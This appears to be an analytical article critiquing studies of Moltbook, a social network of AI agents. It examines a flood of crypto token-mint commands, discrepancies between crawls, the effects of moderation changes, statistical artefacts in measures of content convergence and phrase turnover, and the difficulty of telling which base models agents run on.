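Commands filled nearly all of the newest-posts feed. At that day's posting rate, the ten newest posts covered 2.3 seconds. If commands and other posts were evenly mixed, about two thirds of requests for the ten newest posts returned only commands (0.96¹⁰ = 0.66).

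It is unclear how many agents took part. Moltbook limited each account to one post every 30 minutes, and at that rate the flood would have taken at least 7,425 accounts. But the true number could be lower, because some accounts evidently got around the limit. Brach and colleagues found accounts with up to about 5,000 posts in 12 days, when the limit would have allowed 576.

New accounts probably contributed a lot to the change in the site's content. In data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents that joined in the week after 8 February made about 245,000 posts on their first day, but nobody has checked how many were token commands. If most were, the content changed largely because new accounts arrived to mint tokens, and established agents may have kept posting as before.

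*MoltNet* found 305 complaints from other agents about the commands in submolts that had nothing to do with crypto, including "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Among submolts that discussed the commands, complaints appeared in 70% of the 30 that had received any commands and 50% of the 60 that had received none. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance. There was about one complaint for every 2,000 commands, and no sign that the complaints had any effect.

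### Why another crawl puts the peak two days later

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posting peaked on 11 and 12 February, at less than half the volume Ayan reports for 9 February. *MoltNet*'s figures agree with Ayan's, but both may come from the same crawl, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Both dates make sense given the gaps in the crawls. If no day in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has more than 148,897 posts, their collection has at most 40% of the posts from 9 February. Their crawler may have failed to keep up, or the site may have deleted some posts before the crawler reached them. *MoltNet* merges ten crawls, and the one with the most agents ends on 9 February. Only one of the ten covers 10 February and only two cover 11 February, so *MoltNet* would show a steep fall after the 9th even if posting had stayed high.

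The sizes of two crawls give an estimate of the posting rate after 9 February. Brach and colleagues list 760,000 posts in the crawl that ends that day, and Ayan's data reach about 1.1 million by roughly 12 February. The difference is about 340,000 posts over two or three days, or between 110,000 and 170,000 a day. So posting probably peaked on 9 February, the date Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded as the peak, and then continued at less than half the peak rate for several days.

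Li's data must also be missing most of the flood of token commands, because they contain 226,938 posts for the whole period up to 10 February, fewer than *MoltNet* has for 9 February alone. Li's percentages for themes such as consciousness therefore leave out most of those commands.

### The crypto rule and the rebound

By the time Moltbook introduced its rule against promoting crypto in m/general, on 14 February, the peak had already passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues give these shares for the submolt:

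| Period | Crypto posts in m/general |
|---|---|
| Week before the rule | 40.5% |
| Week after the rule | 35.7% |
| Week before 25 February | 15.1% |
| Week after 25 February | 53.1% |
| Before the March redesign of the checklist | 55.2% |
| Four days after the redesign | 48.4% |

Most of the fall came more than a few days after the rule. Agents may have picked up the new instructions slowly, or the craze may have been fading. People would also have had less reason to mint a token if its supply had run out.

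On 25 February, Moltbook introduced a maths puzzle for new posts and relaxed its advice against following other agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that crypto accounts got past the puzzle or used the looser advice to reach more agents. Moltbook made both changes at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

The rebound may also have been smaller in agents' feeds than in the archive. Posts were supposed to stay hidden until their authors had solved the puzzle, and the share of posts marked as pending rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. If many of the crypto posts were pending, the crawler collected posts that other agents never saw.

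### Did the site's average content settle?

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* measured how the site's content changed up to 8 February, the day before the flood. It averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and compared the daily averages. After the initial burst of activity, the cosine similarity between the daily averages was close to 1, so the average hardly changed.

The daily average can stay steady even when posts vary widely. Suppose half of each day's posts are about fridge doors, represented by (1, 0), and half are about backups, represented by (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) every day, so the similarity between daily averages is 1. But two posts picked at random from different days are on the same subject only half the time, so their average similarity is 0.5. The study found this pattern on Moltbook, where similarity between individual posts stayed low.

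The early rise in similarity between daily averages may have little to do with agents. An average of a few posts depends heavily on which posts happen to be in it. If posts on any day come from the same unchanging mix, with an average similarity of ρ between them, then two daily averages of n posts each should have a similarity of roughly

ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.1, that gives 0.53 for 10 posts a day, 0.92 for 100 and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook went from a handful of posts on its first evening to tens of thousands a day, so its daily averages would have appeared to settle quickly even if the mix of subjects had never changed.

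The study also compared each post with the ten posts from the same day that had the most similar embeddings. This local similarity rose for about three days and then levelled off. If agents had kept imitating each other more closely, it should have continued to rise.

Growth in the number of posts could also explain this rise, because a post has closer neighbours among 40,000 posts than among 400. The method as described doesn't hold the number of posts constant. Taking a random sample of, say, 1,000 posts from each day would show whether any real convergence remains. The three-day figure is best read as an upper limit on how long local convergence lasted, since there may not have been any.

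On 9 February, 96% of posts were token commands, so two posts picked at random would both have been commands 92% of the time (0.96²). A measure that included these commands would show extreme convergence in a single day, even if the site's conversations were as varied as before.

### Phrases kept changing

The same study tracked phrases of one to five words. It counted a phrase as born on the day it first appeared and dead the day after it last appeared. New phrases made up a large share of the total at first, then a smaller but steady share. Old phrases also kept disappearing, so the site didn't settle on a fixed vocabulary.

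The start and end of the data distort these rates. Every phrase is new on the first day, so the birth rate starts at 100%. Near the end, a phrase can look dead only because the data stop. For example, if agents use "fridge door" on 30 January, 2 February and 6 February, and the data end on 8 February, the phrase counts as dying on 7 February. If the data had ended on 5 February, it would have counted as dying on 3 February, even though agents used it again on 6 February.

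The rates also give equal weight to a phrase that two agents used once each and one that appeared in thousands of posts. Rare wording makes up most of such a list. Brach and colleagues found that 43.3% of the different words in their data occurred only once. High turnover therefore doesn't mean that the best-known themes were short-lived, because thousands of rare phrases could appear and disappear while a few catchphrases stayed popular.

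Brach and colleagues describe the language as highly repetitive. They counted 170,419 different words among 23.2 million in total, a ratio of 0.007. This ratio falls as any collection of text grows, because common words keep recurring while new ones become harder to find. They say 0.007 is low even for a collection of this size, but they don't give a figure for human text of the same length.

### Individual agents and the longer run

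Agents didn't generally move towards the site's average, and they didn't move together in any other direction either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* compared each agent's change with the average change across agents and found that the similarities centred on zero.

The most active agents changed least, which the study calls inertia. Some of this is the same averaging effect as before. If an agent's writing never changes and its posts have a similarity of 0.3 to one another, the averages of the first and second halves of its posts should have a similarity of about 0.68 when it has ten posts and 0.96 when it has a hundred, so the agent with ten posts would seem to have changed much more. The study acknowledges that small samples may contribute to the difference.

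Over a longer period, posts became slightly more varied overall. Li and colleagues drew random posts from across 42 submolts each week for 18 weeks and found that the average similarity between posts fell by 0.003 a week, or about 0.05 in total. Over the same period, posts within some individual submolts grew more alike.

Without m/general, the sample doesn't represent the whole platform. A change in the mix of submolts could also account for such a small fall. The largest of the 42 submolts was m/introductions, where posts tend to resemble each other. If fewer agents introduced themselves as newcomers became rare, the remaining posts would be more varied without any agent changing its style.

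### Which models do the agents use?

Researchers can't easily compare convergence between models because Moltbook's public data rarely show which model an agent runs on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents name a model in their profile, and that 89.0% of those name Claude. Across 108,490 profiles, that would be about 1,450 agents naming Claude and 180 naming any other model.

These agents may not be typical. Some owners and models may be more likely than others to mention the model, so Claude's true share could be well below 89%. A profile can also be out of date, since an owner can switch models without editing it.

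*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) looked for model names in 22,250 introduction posts by 10,465 agents in 17 newcomer submolts. It labeled about 35% of the agents, but most of the labels were "OpenClaw", which doesn't reveal the base model.

| Label | Agents | Agents with a drift estimate | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 6,696 | 446 | 0.0284 |
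| OpenClaw | 2,359 | 110 | 0.0309 |
| Claude | 1,014 | 82 | 0.0318 |
| GPT | 35 | Too few | Not given |

Drift here is how much an agent's own writing changed over time. The averages are close, but the table can't show whether Claude and GPT agents drifted differently, because the study had too few GPT agents to estimate their drift. The unlabelled agents probably include many that run on Claude. Even a good comparison of drift wouldn't measure convergence, because two agents can each change a lot without becoming more alike.

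The model labels are rough. The search terms for Claude included Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, which are names of Claude models but also ordinary words. An agent that introduced itself as a writer of haiku could end up in the Claude group, and so could one that only mentioned Claude.

The sample is also too unbalanced to show whether a theme crossed from one model to another. If 1% of agents took up the fridge-door joke, whatever their model, about ten of the 1,014 Claude agents would make it, but there would be a 70% chance that none of the 35 GPT agents did. A researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the joke was peculiar to Claude.

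### Identifying models from their writing

Under controlled conditions, software can accurately identify a model from its writing. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) identified the base model behind a conversation with 98% accuracy, and distinguished two sizes of the same open model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the time.

Guessing each agent's model family with 98% accuracy would be enough to remove most of the confusion between contagion and shared models. In the earlier example with two model families, matching agents on guesses that were 80% accurate reduced the false effect only from 3.1 percentage points to 2.0. With 98% accuracy, the false effect falls to about 0.2 points.

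Moltbook is a harder test because researchers can't always hold a conversation with the agent, as they could in the controlled study. Of the agents that have posted there, 29% did so only once, and many don't answer comments. A forum agent may also run on a model that is new to the software. Researchers could check how well the method works on Moltbook by trying it on posts from volunteers who disclose their models.

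### Comparisons of known models

There is little direct evidence about how agents on different models behave on a forum. The week-long experiment by Wilson and colleagues had only one agent on each alternative model, so it can't measure how quickly themes converged.

Brach and colleagues analyzed Moltbook's communities, authors, vocabulary, sentiment and topics, but didn't compare base models. They describe much of the site's apparent culture as "isolated or weakly connected posts that share a common style". They link its mostly neutral or friendly tone to companies training models to be agreeable. That is a plausible common cause, but they don't know which model each agent ran on, so they can't check whether agents on different models sounded equally friendly.

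Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, may be a better place to look. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* lists it with about 65,000 agents over several months and describes its models as preset. If its operators recorded which model each agent used, they could make a daily count of the agents on each model that took up a new phrase.

The token commands are the clearest case of rapid spread across accounts, but they don't show whether themes cross between models. Any model can reproduce a line of 50 or so characters, and a script can post it without using a model. A better test would be a loosely worded theme, such as the fridge-door joke, that started among agents on one model. If agents on other models began making the joke more often after reading it, it would have crossed between models. Nobody has yet documented such a case on Moltbook where the agents' models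 were known.
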